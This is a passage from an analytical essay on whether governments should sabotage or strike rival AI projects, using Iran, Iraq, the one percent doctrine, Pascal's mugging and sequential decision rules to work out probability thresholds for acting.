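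A later US intelligence assessment found a smaller effect. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. That estimate had not changed after two months of the second war, which began in February 2026.

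The gain was therefore about six months, measured from when Iran decides to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and US agencies believe it stopped designing a warhead in 2003. If Iran never decides to build a bomb, the gain will not have delayed anything.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the uranium apparently survived. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the material was probably in underground sites that American bombs cannot reach.

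The setback may be larger than six months. Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to War on the Rocks, and the former weapons inspector David Albright thinks Iran is now less likely to be able to build a bomb that works as intended. According to The Jerusalem Post, his institute also found that the 2026 strikes concentrated on sites for turning enriched uranium into a weapon. They did little new damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins.

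The attacks also left outsiders knowing less. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities.

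Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The estimate of nine months to a year depends on what Iran still has, so this also makes the estimate less reliable.

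There are also signs that Iran has moved some of its nuclear work elsewhere. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes work at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near one of the bombed plants. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges there in fall 2025. Iran International's *Construction surges at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) adds that the complex may not yet be able to enrich uranium.

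The evidence for acceleration is weaker. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's motive for building a weapon may be growing as the war goes on, but this does not show that Iran has decided to build one.

### What an attack on an AI project could destroy

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage under MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They think AI projects are highly vulnerable. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centers are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

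In one respect, AI should be an easier target than Iran's nuclear program. Chips need large amounts of electricity and cooling to run, whereas uranium can be stored in a tunnel for years and remain useful.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the time and effort an owner spent protecting its facilities would make it less competitive. Even sabotage that destroyed little could therefore slow a rival by forcing it to spend money on defense. Delaney adds that tampering with a model, or merely claiming to have done so, might make its owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

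These arguments support a delay better than they support prevention. A country that lost its chips or its suppliers for a year would still have its researchers and their knowledge, and could resume the work once it had replacements.

### What would survive

A finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the owner can copy to another site. A strike on the data center would probably become much less effective once the owner had made a copy, because it would no longer destroy the model. The strike could still limit how widely the owner used the model, since the owner would need chips to run it, and a great many of them to run a large fleet of AI researchers.

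An owner that expected an attack could also harden its data centers or split the training across many sites. Delaney thinks the United States might continue this way despite Chinese attacks, although chips are currently concentrated in a few places. According to Reiter, Iraq, Iran and North Korea learned from the Osirak raid to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities. A strike on one AI project could therefore make the next strike less effective, even if the next target is in another country.

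Better algorithms would let the owner recover without replacing all its chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer that lost half its chips could match its earlier results within five months, and one that lost 90 percent could do so in about 15 months. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 17,000 in a year and fewer than 3,000 in two, and a cluster that small would be much easier to hide.

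These calculations probably make recovery look too easy. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the attack would slow their progress too. But developers elsewhere would keep finding improvements, and the target could adopt any they published.

Those other developers are also a reason to doubt that stopping one project would achieve much. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best models that the public can use but not download. If the danger comes from a level of capability that several developers will soon reach, destroying the leading project might delay it by only a few months. Governments also couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

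The gap between the leading developer and the others might widen if the leader stopped, because the others learn from its work. A small gap also matters less to a government that mainly fears dominance, since a country with close competitors is less likely to dominate them. It matters much more to a government that fears losing control of AI, because that government would have to stop every project that came near the dangerous level.

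### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts the chance of a slowdown of at least six months at about 25 percent. This is the product of a 70 percent chance that China fears disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it then causes such a delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down.

The multiplication is correct if each 60 percent already takes the earlier events as given, which is how Delaney words them. But he also calls the premises "largely independent", while noting that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose the United States would back down in 60 percent of cases overall, and China can partly predict which ones. China acts in 80 percent of the cases where the United States would back down, and in 30 percent of the others. It still acts 60 percent of the time, but the United States now backs down in 80 percent of the cases in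 which China acts, which raises the product to 34 percent.

The 25 percent figure also leaves out some ways sabotage could slow AI. The United States might decide not to race because it expected sabotage, and China would never have to act. Or China might cause a six-month delay without making the United States back down. On Delaney's figures, the chance that China causes such a delay is 42 percent, whatever the United States does next. The 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that China causes a delay and the United States then gives up the race.

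The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each credence gives 39 percent, and subtracting ten gives 15 percent.

These figures don't measure how effective an attack would be. A Chinese government deciding whether to attack would already know whether it feared disempowerment. It would need to estimate how likely the United States was to back down and how much of the loss the resulting slowdown would remove. If the United States had a 60 percent chance of backing down, the slowdown removed half the loss, and an American refusal left the loss unchanged, the effectiveness would be 0.3. In the running example, that would put the threshold at 67 percent.

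### Conditions for relying on threats

A government might hope that its threats of sabotage will slow rivals for years and seldom need to be carried out. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that such a regime would be stable only if countries could see much of each other's AI projects and could sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models require many thousands of advanced chips, but they might not if training needed far fewer.

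Barnett and Scher say the projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from obtaining the models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the work and interfere with it. Delaney similarly suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

Such a middle level exists only as long as governments are much better at breaking in than everyone else. If AI tools made criminals nearly as capable, any project that a rival government could break into would be vulnerable to criminals too. Sabotage would then achieve less, because it could not destroy the copies that criminals had stolen.

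Even if these conditions held, Barnett and Scher would rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, and they want researchers to study how governments could move from threatening sabotage to an agreement that each side could verify. Such an agreement would be one way to use the time gained by a delay.

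## When the possible loss is treated as overriding: the one percent doctrine

Some people think that if a possible loss is bad enough, a government should act without weighing how likely the loss is. The best-known rule of this kind is the one percent doctrine, named after a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

### Cheney's remark

In November 2001, intelligence advisers told US Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, in Kandahar, Afghanistan, about a month before the September 11 attacks. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who retells the story in the London Review of Books (2008), adds that a Libyan informant had told the CIA about an earlier offer by Mahmood's organization to help Libya build nuclear weapons. Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that al-Qaeda had received a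 similar offer.

*Summer Reading* (Petzold, 2006) quotes Cheney's answer from Suskind's book. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis". Cheney was talking about one case, but Suskind argues that the idea guided the Bush administration's policy from then on.

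The doctrine combines a mistaken idea with a sound one, that a small chance of a huge loss can justify action. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) gives the example of a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, which would justify much trouble and expense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precautionary rules, agrees that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster.

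The mistake is to treat the small chance as a certainty. The defense analyst Benjamin Friedman (not the Friedman who surveyed NATO officials) explains why in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008). Someone who faces a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 problem should pay at most $100 to prevent it, but will pay up to $10,000 if they think the problem is certain.

In the running example, a strike on a project with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous would cost 20 and prevent an expected loss of 0.6. Under the doctrine, it would appear to prevent a loss of 60. By the threshold formula, acting at 1 percent is right only if the action costs no more than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent if the project were dangerous.

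Some preventive actions do little harm. Pakistan detained and questioned Mahmood in late 2001, which did almost no harm compared with a nuclear attack. The doctrine therefore gave a reasonable answer in a case like the one Cheney was discussing, as long as the response was an interrogation and not a war.

### What the rule leaves out

Suppose a government applies the doctrine to 100 foreign AI projects, each with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and strikes them all. On average, one of them is dangerous, so the strikes prevent a loss of 60, but they cause a loss of 2,000 and start about 20 wars. The government overlooks this because, under the doctrine, it treats each of the 99 harmless projects as dangerous too.

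Waldron illustrates the doctrine's consequences with the case of a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden. Many opponents of torture would make an exception if torture were the only way to find the bomb in time. In reality, nobody could be sure that the bomb existed or that the prisoner knew about it. Under the doctrine, this uncertainty wouldn't matter, so interrogators could torture a hundred people for the sake of one who might know something.

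The doctrine also makes most evidence pointless. Petzold notes that almost any hunch has at least a 1 percent chance of being right, and that once a government has begun to respond, it has no use for further analysis. Evidence could still spare a harmless project by lowering the probability of danger below 1 percent. But if that probability started at 33 percent, the evidence would have to be about 50 times as likely to appear for a harmless project as for a dangerous one. An all-clear from the warning method described earlier is only nine times as likely.

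Far more threats pass the 1 percent test than any government can deal with. In 2003, according to Waldron, American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers repeatedly filled Grand Central Station in New York because of messages that turned out not to exist. If a government faces 50 unrelated threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real, the average number of real threats is about 0.5, but under the doctrine it would have to respond to all 50.

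In practice, governments choose which dangers to apply the doctrine to. Petzold points out that even people who doubt the dangers of climate change should give them a 1 percent chance, yet the Bush administration did not treat those dangers as certain. Friedman thinks arguments about precaution are really about which dangers people care about most. If he is right, a government that invokes the doctrine against a foreign AI project has probably picked that danger for reasons other than the doctrine, and should explain them.

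Regulators have had a similar debate about the precautionary principle, a family of rules for protecting health and the environment. The weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Stern and Wiener argue that the US National Security Strategy of 2002 applied the strong version to terrorism. They also note that conservatives who rejected precaution against climate change embraced it against Iraq, while many environmentalists did the opposite.

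The strong version of the precautionary principle has a logical problem that the one percent doctrine shares. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle "leads in no directions at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. He thinks people miss this because they focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how likely those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of their own intervention.

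The strike in the running example has a 20 percent chance of starting a war. If the government treats that chance as a certainty too, the strike adds a loss of 84 and leaves 40 of the original loss, for a total of 124. Leaving the project alone results in a loss of 100. The strike is therefore the worse choice when the doctrine is applied to both dangers, even though the doctrine seemed to require it.

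### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The war is the best-documented case of a government that worried far more about a missed threat than about a false alarm. It is not a pure case of the one percent doctrine, because few of the war's supporters thought the chance that he had them was as low as one percent. Waldron suggests that people who sincerely suspected Iraq might have put the chance at one in three or one in five, and the intelligence agencies sounded much more confident.

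In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They also thought it had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make more, was producing chemical weapons again, and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel that President Bush appointed, concludes that all these judgments were wrong. About the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations' range limit.

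The analysts had good reason to be suspicious at first, because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than any intelligence agency had thought. But their suspicion became a presumption, and in the commission's view they began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, most agencies decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said that these were for rockets too, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story. If analysts would have taken either an admission or a denial as a sign of guilt, they could not learn anything from Iraq's answer.

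Nearly all the information about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Frequent reports in the president's daily intelligence briefing also made the case seem better confirmed than it was, because readers could mistake several reports from the same source for independent alarms.

Politicians reversed the burden of proof as well. "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein," the White House press secretary said in December 2002. Stern and Wiener doubt that Saddam could have met it, because the United States would have suspected him of having more weapons if he had handed some over, and accused him of stonewalling if he had said he had none. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no such weapons, but US agencies were not persuaded. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said that the Bush administration had taken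 "unaccounted for" to mean "existing".

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, spent more than a year looking for the weapons. PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq* says its leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had begun destroying them in 1991 and had none by 1996. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the group's finding that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended, mainly ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. Another PBS report (2004) says Saddam had wanted the world to think he was better armed than he was. Duelfer thought in retrospect that Iraq's decision to readmit the inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles.

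RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) reports that Bush defended the invasion on the day of Duelfer's testimony. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready to use but said the findings also showed that "sanctions were not working", according to Salon (2004). Blair had a point, since Saddam did intend to rebuild weapons after sanctions ended, but that intention was a much weaker reason for war than the weapons the two governments had described.

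The war cost far more than its planners expected. The Bush administration seems to have predicted a cost of less than $100 billion, and it apparently dismissed an economic adviser for publicly estimating $100 billion to $200 billion. Stern and Wiener report that direct federal spending had passed $150 billion by mid-2005. They also cite an estimate by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, which includes a monetary value for lost lives, that the war had cost $428 billion by 2005 and avoided $116 billion in other costs. That estimate left out the war's effects on terrorism and oil prices.

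By June 2005, Iraq Body Count had recorded about 24,000 civilian deaths. A household survey in *The Lancet* had already put the number at around 100,000 by October 2004. When American troops left at the end of 2011, Iraq Body Count's total was over 100,000, and nearly 4,500 American troops had died.

Stern and Wiener's example of a 1 percent annual chance of 500,000 deaths can serve as a rough test of the doctrine. If the threat from Iraq had been that large and the war had removed it completely, the war would have saved an expected 5,000 lives a year and taken more than 20 years to save as many people as it killed. At a 20 percent annual chance, it would have taken about one year. Under the doctrine, officials would ignore the difference between 1 and 20 percent, which in this case could decide whether the war was worthwhile.

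A full comparison would also count the people Saddam would have killed if he had stayed in power. Before the war, Steven Davis and other economists forecast that removing him would save at least 10,000 Iraqi lives a year, so they expected the war to do more good than harm. But they also expected the war to cause about 35,000 deaths over 30 years, and it caused roughly that many in less than three years.

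Stern and Wiener accept that a low probability that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could have justified the invasion if the war had been as cheap and safe as its supporters predicted. They criticize the public debate for focusing on whether the weapons existed, since the war might have done more harm than good even if they did.

### Why officials fear a missed threat more

McClelland suspects that the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks made intelligence agencies more willing to risk a false alarm over Iraq. The agencies had also underestimated earlier weapons programs, including China's and India's. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler noted that memories of past failures can lead analysts to overestimate the next threat.

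Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general who studied Israel's mistakes about Iraq, gave a more personal explanation. After the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israel punished the people it held responsible, and analysts learned that gloomy forecasts were safer. As Stern and Wiener summarize his argument, an analyst who correctly predicts a disaster becomes a hero, while one who predicts one that never happens escapes attention because everyone is relieved.

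Suppose an official expects ten times as much blame for leaving a dangerous project alone as for striking a harmless one. If the official wanted only to minimize blame, they would recommend a strike once the probability of danger passed 9 percent. In the running example, the losses to the country support a threshold of 33 percent. The official's interests would match the country's only if the blame for a missed threat were twice the blame for a false alarm.

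The asymmetry does not always hold. The false alarm over Iraq damaged the reputations of Bush, Blair and their intelligence agencies, and the doubtful strike on al-Shifa seems to have made American officials more cautious. In both cases, though, outsiders could examine the sites afterwards and see what was missing. A false alarm about an AI project might never be discovered, so officials would have little reason to fear blame for it.

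The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis. So fear of blame is only part of the explanation, and protecting analysts from politicians would not have been enough.

Stern and Wiener want a separate office to review the costs and risks of proposed security measures in advance, as the White House already does for environmental regulations. It could ask what would happen if the intelligence were wrong, or if it were right but the action failed. The office would help only if its own staff did not also expect to be blamed mostly for missed threats.

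### More careful forms of precaution

Sunstein later proposed precautionary principles of his own, including in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the book that Waldron reviewed. He wants governments to consider the expected harm from catastrophes even when they are unlikely, and to pay something extra to avoid them, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. When harm would be irreversible, he also wants governments to pay to keep options open. In each case, they would still have to weigh the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates.

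Giving extra weight to catastrophe can lower the threshold a good deal. If the government in the running example counted the loss from a dangerous project at three times its ordinary value, the threshold for a strike would fall from 33 to 11 percent. But a war could be a catastrophe too. If the government also tripled the loss from a war, the threshold would rise back to 29 percent.

Sunstein also sees a limited role for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions for using it in 2006, which he adapted from John Rawls:

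- The decider has no reliable probabilities.
- The decider cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody should accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a policy by imagining something absurd.

A strike on an AI project might meet the condition about probabilities, since nobody knows the base rate, but it fits the other conditions less well. The people who would lose a peaceful world or a cure for a disease care a great deal about them, and the strike could itself lead to a nuclear war. Maximin may not even favor a strike. Leaving the project alone leads at worst to a loss of 100, while a strike leads at worst to a loss of 184, if the project survives at a hidden site and a war begins. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a war cannot make it any worse, so both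 options have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases, and suggests that several different practices borrowed from navigation would match them better. That objection matters less here because the difficulty with a strike arises from Gardiner's own conditions.

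Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot give precise probabilities should decide as though the probabilities were unfavorable. Risk avoidance gives extra weight to worse outcomes even if the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle, and describes versions that give the worst case more attention, but not all of it.

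Suppose a government is averse to ambiguity and thinks the probability that an AI project is dangerous is between 5 and 50 percent. It would assume 50 percent and strike, since the expected loss is 40 from striking and 50 from holding back. But if it also thinks the chance that a strike leads to war is between 5 and 50 percent, it should assume 50 percent there too. The expected loss from striking then rises to 64, so the government should hold back. In this example, the government strikes only if it assumes the worst about the AI project but not about war.

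### Pascal's mugging

Defending the one percent doctrine on the grounds that the loss of all humanity is unlimited would also justify strikes against negligible risks. Any chance of an unlimited loss would outweigh any harm from a strike, so a chance of one in a trillion would be as good a reason to strike as a chance of 1 percent.

Philosophers know the problem as Pascal's mugging, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a version Nick Bostrom published two years later, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can do this is only one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so Pascal gives up his wallet. However small a probability Pascal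 had named, the mugger could have promised a reward large enough to outweigh it.

A government that followed this reasoning would be at the mercy of anyone with a sufficiently terrible story about a rival's data center. Several replies would protect it:

- **Limit the value.** If there is a maximum to how good or bad any outcome can be, the mugger cannot keep raising the stakes. The drawback is that close to the limit, even an enormous additional loss hardly counts.
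- **Ignore tiny probabilities.** This matches how people live, but any cutoff is arbitrary. Someone could also divide one serious danger into many small ones, each below the cutoff, and ignore them all.
- **Lower the probability as the stakes rise.** The economist Robin Hanson argued that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone who claims to be should meet with more doubt the larger the number.
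- **Look for the opposite possibility.** Another stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Similarly, the project that a government destroys might have been the one that would prevent a catastrophe.

Some philosophers accept the mugger's conclusion. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that anyone who rejects it has to give up other principles that seem at least as hard to deny.

None of this justifies dismissing a real 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is much larger than the probabilities in these puzzles. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. For preventive action, the reply about opposite possibilities is the most useful, because a strike could also end in disaster, and some of the ways that could happen are not remote.

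### Yudkowsky's argument for enforcing a ban

In the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track every advanced chip and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

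Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The headline overstates his position, since his own article accepts a risk of nuclear war but does not call for one. That war was also hypothetical, so judging the objection requires an estimate of how likely each disaster is.

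Readers also disagreed about whom the policy would target. Some took it as an ordinary proposal for a treaty with serious penalties. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it would permit attacks on countries that had never signed. The quoted words support the commenter. Governments can agree in advance to let others punish them for breaking a treaty, but a country that has not signed has not consented to this and would probably regard an airstrike as an act of war.

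Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the one percent doctrine. He wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. At a 95 percent probability of danger, the strike in the running example would prevent an expected loss of 57 while causing a loss of 20. It would be worthwhile even with a 60 percent chance of war. Someone who rejects his conclusion should dispute his probability or his assumption that airstrikes would work. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, similarly wrote that almost everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 percent and support them if it were above 50 percent.

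Many estimates fall between those figures. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten.

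People who think the risk is 10 percent or more need not treat it as a certainty, because a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to spend heavily on prevention. It does not automatically justify a missile strike, however. In the running example, 10 percent is well below the threshold, and it is the risk from AI as a whole. The risk from any one project is probably lower.

### Catastrophe on both sides of the choice

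A very low threshold is better justified by counting future generations than by treating the possible loss as unlimited. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing, while people could eventually recover from a war. If future generations count, the loss from extinction could be thousands of times the loss from a war.

The difference is smaller for someone who counts only people alive today. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the death of all 8 billion people is a loss of 100, such a war would be a loss of about 60. A strike with a 20 percent chance of starting that war would still have a threshold of about 27 percent.

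Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction so large that ordinary costs hardly affect the threshold. But an action can also do permanent damage. A nuclear war might destroy civilization so thoroughly that it never recovered. A coalition that gained enough power to police every computer in the world might become a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Let r be the probability that the action leads to something as bad as extinction and as irreversible. When r is small and other costs are negligible, acting pays only if the probability of danger is above roughly

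r/e

where e is again the action's effectiveness. The size of the loss has dropped out of the formula because it is the same on both sides. However terrible extinction is, the threshold cannot fall below this level.

If a strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, and one such war in 20 would end in permanent collapse, r is 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7 percent. If one such war in four would end in permanent collapse, the threshold is about 8 percent. A near-zero threshold would be right only for an action that almost never led to irreversible harm, such as an inspection the owner had agreed to.

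Concern for future generations can therefore justify acting on a much lower probability than the 33 percent in the running example. Ord's estimates support this, since he put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at only about one in a thousand. But r is at least as hard to estimate as the probability that a project is dangerous. A government repeats the doctrine's mistake if it accepts a rough guess about the AI but demands solid proof that a war could end civilization.

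The danger of a bad permanent order also depends on how a coalition designs its powers. Suppose the strike has a 1 percent chance of leading to permanent collapse, and the coalition's new powers add a 2 percent chance of lasting tyranny. The threshold is then about 5 percent. If the coalition's members could remove the risk of tyranny, for example by making the powers expire unless every member votes to renew them, the threshold would fall back to 1.7 percent. People who want to be able to act early against AI therefore have a strong reason to support firm limits on whoever acts.

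## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

A government that is unsure about an AI project can often delay its decision while it gathers more evidence. In the meantime, the owner may copy the model, harden the site or finish the work. Waiting is worthwhile if the new evidence is likely to improve the decision more than the delay weakens the government's ability to act.

### What a test is worth

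In the running example, suppose the probability of danger is 40 percent. A strike would prevent an expected loss of 24 and cause a loss of 20, so striking at once is better by 4 than leaving the project alone.

The government could instead run a test first and strike only if the test flags the project. The test flags 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. While the government waits for the result, the effectiveness of a strike falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance that the project is dangerous and flagged is 36 percent, and the chance that it is harmless and flagged is 6 percent. The government therefore strikes 42 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 8.4, and prevents an expected loss of 18. The gain is 9.6, more than twice the gain from striking at once.

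The improvement of 5.6 is the value of the information minus the harm done by the delay. Sparing most of the harmless projects saves 10.8, but the test misses a few dangerous projects, which loses 1.6, and the later strikes work less well, which loses another 3.6.

If the government could learn the truth immediately, it would strike only dangerous projects and gain 16. That is 12 more than the 4 it gains by striking now, so no evidence can be worth more than 12. A test is worth nothing if the government would strike whatever the result. That is the case at a 95 percent probability of danger, because the project would still have a 68 percent chance of being dangerous after the test found nothing. Waiting when no new evidence is coming only makes the strike less effective, and in the example the government would lose the whole gain of 4.

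Waiting is better unless the later strike's effectiveness drops below about 34 percent. That corresponds to a 43 percent chance that a dangerous project moves out of a strike's reach during the wait without the government noticing.

The option to wait also raises the threshold for striking immediately. If effectiveness falls to 0.5, the government should strike at once only when the probability of danger is above 58 percent, compared with 33 percent when it had to decide immediately. Below 7 percent, it should leave the project alone, because even an alarm would not justify a strike. Between 7 and 58 percent, it should wait for the test.

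### When neither choice can be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A planner who preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but flooding it is irreversible. If the planner expects to learn more, preserving the valley has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. The dam should then go ahead only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by more than that amount, even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages, and ignore what they may learn, will choose irreversible projects too often.

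A missile strike resembles the dam, since the government cannot undo it if the AI project turns out to have been harmless. But the valley stays as it is while the planner waits, whereas a dangerous AI project may cause an equally irreversible catastrophe while the government waits. Someone who wants to avoid irreversible mistakes could therefore argue for either striking or waiting. Climate policy raises the same difficulty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but a country cannot recover money spent on power plants it turns out not to need.

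The government therefore cannot decide on irreversibility alone and still has to compare the sizes of the losses. If the loss from the catastrophe in the example were 200 instead of 100, striking at once would gain 28 and waiting would gain 27.6, so the government should no longer wait. If the loss from the strike also doubled, perhaps because a war would be worse than expected, waiting would again be better, with a gain of 19.2 compared with 8 for striking at once.

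A strike cannot be undone, but a decision to wait can be reversed until the project has advanced too far to stop. The risk of reaching that point grows over time, so waiting a week for a decisive report is much easier to justify than waiting a year for a vague one.

### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

Intelligence usually arrives as a series of reports, and after each one the government can strike, stand down or keep watching. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for decisions like this in 1943, when the US military wanted to know how soon it could stop an ammunition test. The usual method was to fire a fixed number of rounds, even if the early ones had made the answer obvious.

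Under Wald's rule, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the evidence so far. If the product reaches an upper bound, the observer acts. If it falls to a lower bound, the observer stands down, and between the two the observer keeps watching. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α and a tolerated miss rate β, the bounds are approximately

upper bound = (1 − β)/α

lower bound = β/(1 − α)

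In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an analyst checks after each observation whether the evidence is strong enough to decide or whether to collect more. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when the observations are independent and equally informative, no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose a government gets one report a month on a project that it initially thinks has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous project produces a worrying report in two months out of three, and a harmless one in one month out of three, so each worrying report doubles the odds of danger and each reassuring report halves them. The government strikes when worrying reports outnumber reassuring ones by a chosen number, and stands down when reassuring reports outnumber worrying ones by the same number.

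The last three columns of the table give the expected gain compared with leaving the project alone. In the first, a strike stays equally effective however long the government waits. In the other two, a dangerous project has a 3 or 10 percent chance each month of getting beyond the reach of a strike without the government noticing.

| Lead needed | Stand down at / strike at | Wrong decisions | Average wait | Gain if the window stays open | Gain at 3% a month | Gain at 10% a month |
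|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% / 57% | 33% | 1 month | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 14% / 73% | 20% | 3.6 months | 10.4 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8% / 84% | 11% | 7 months | 12.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4% / 91% | 6% | 10.6 months | 14.4 | 8.5 | 0.8 |

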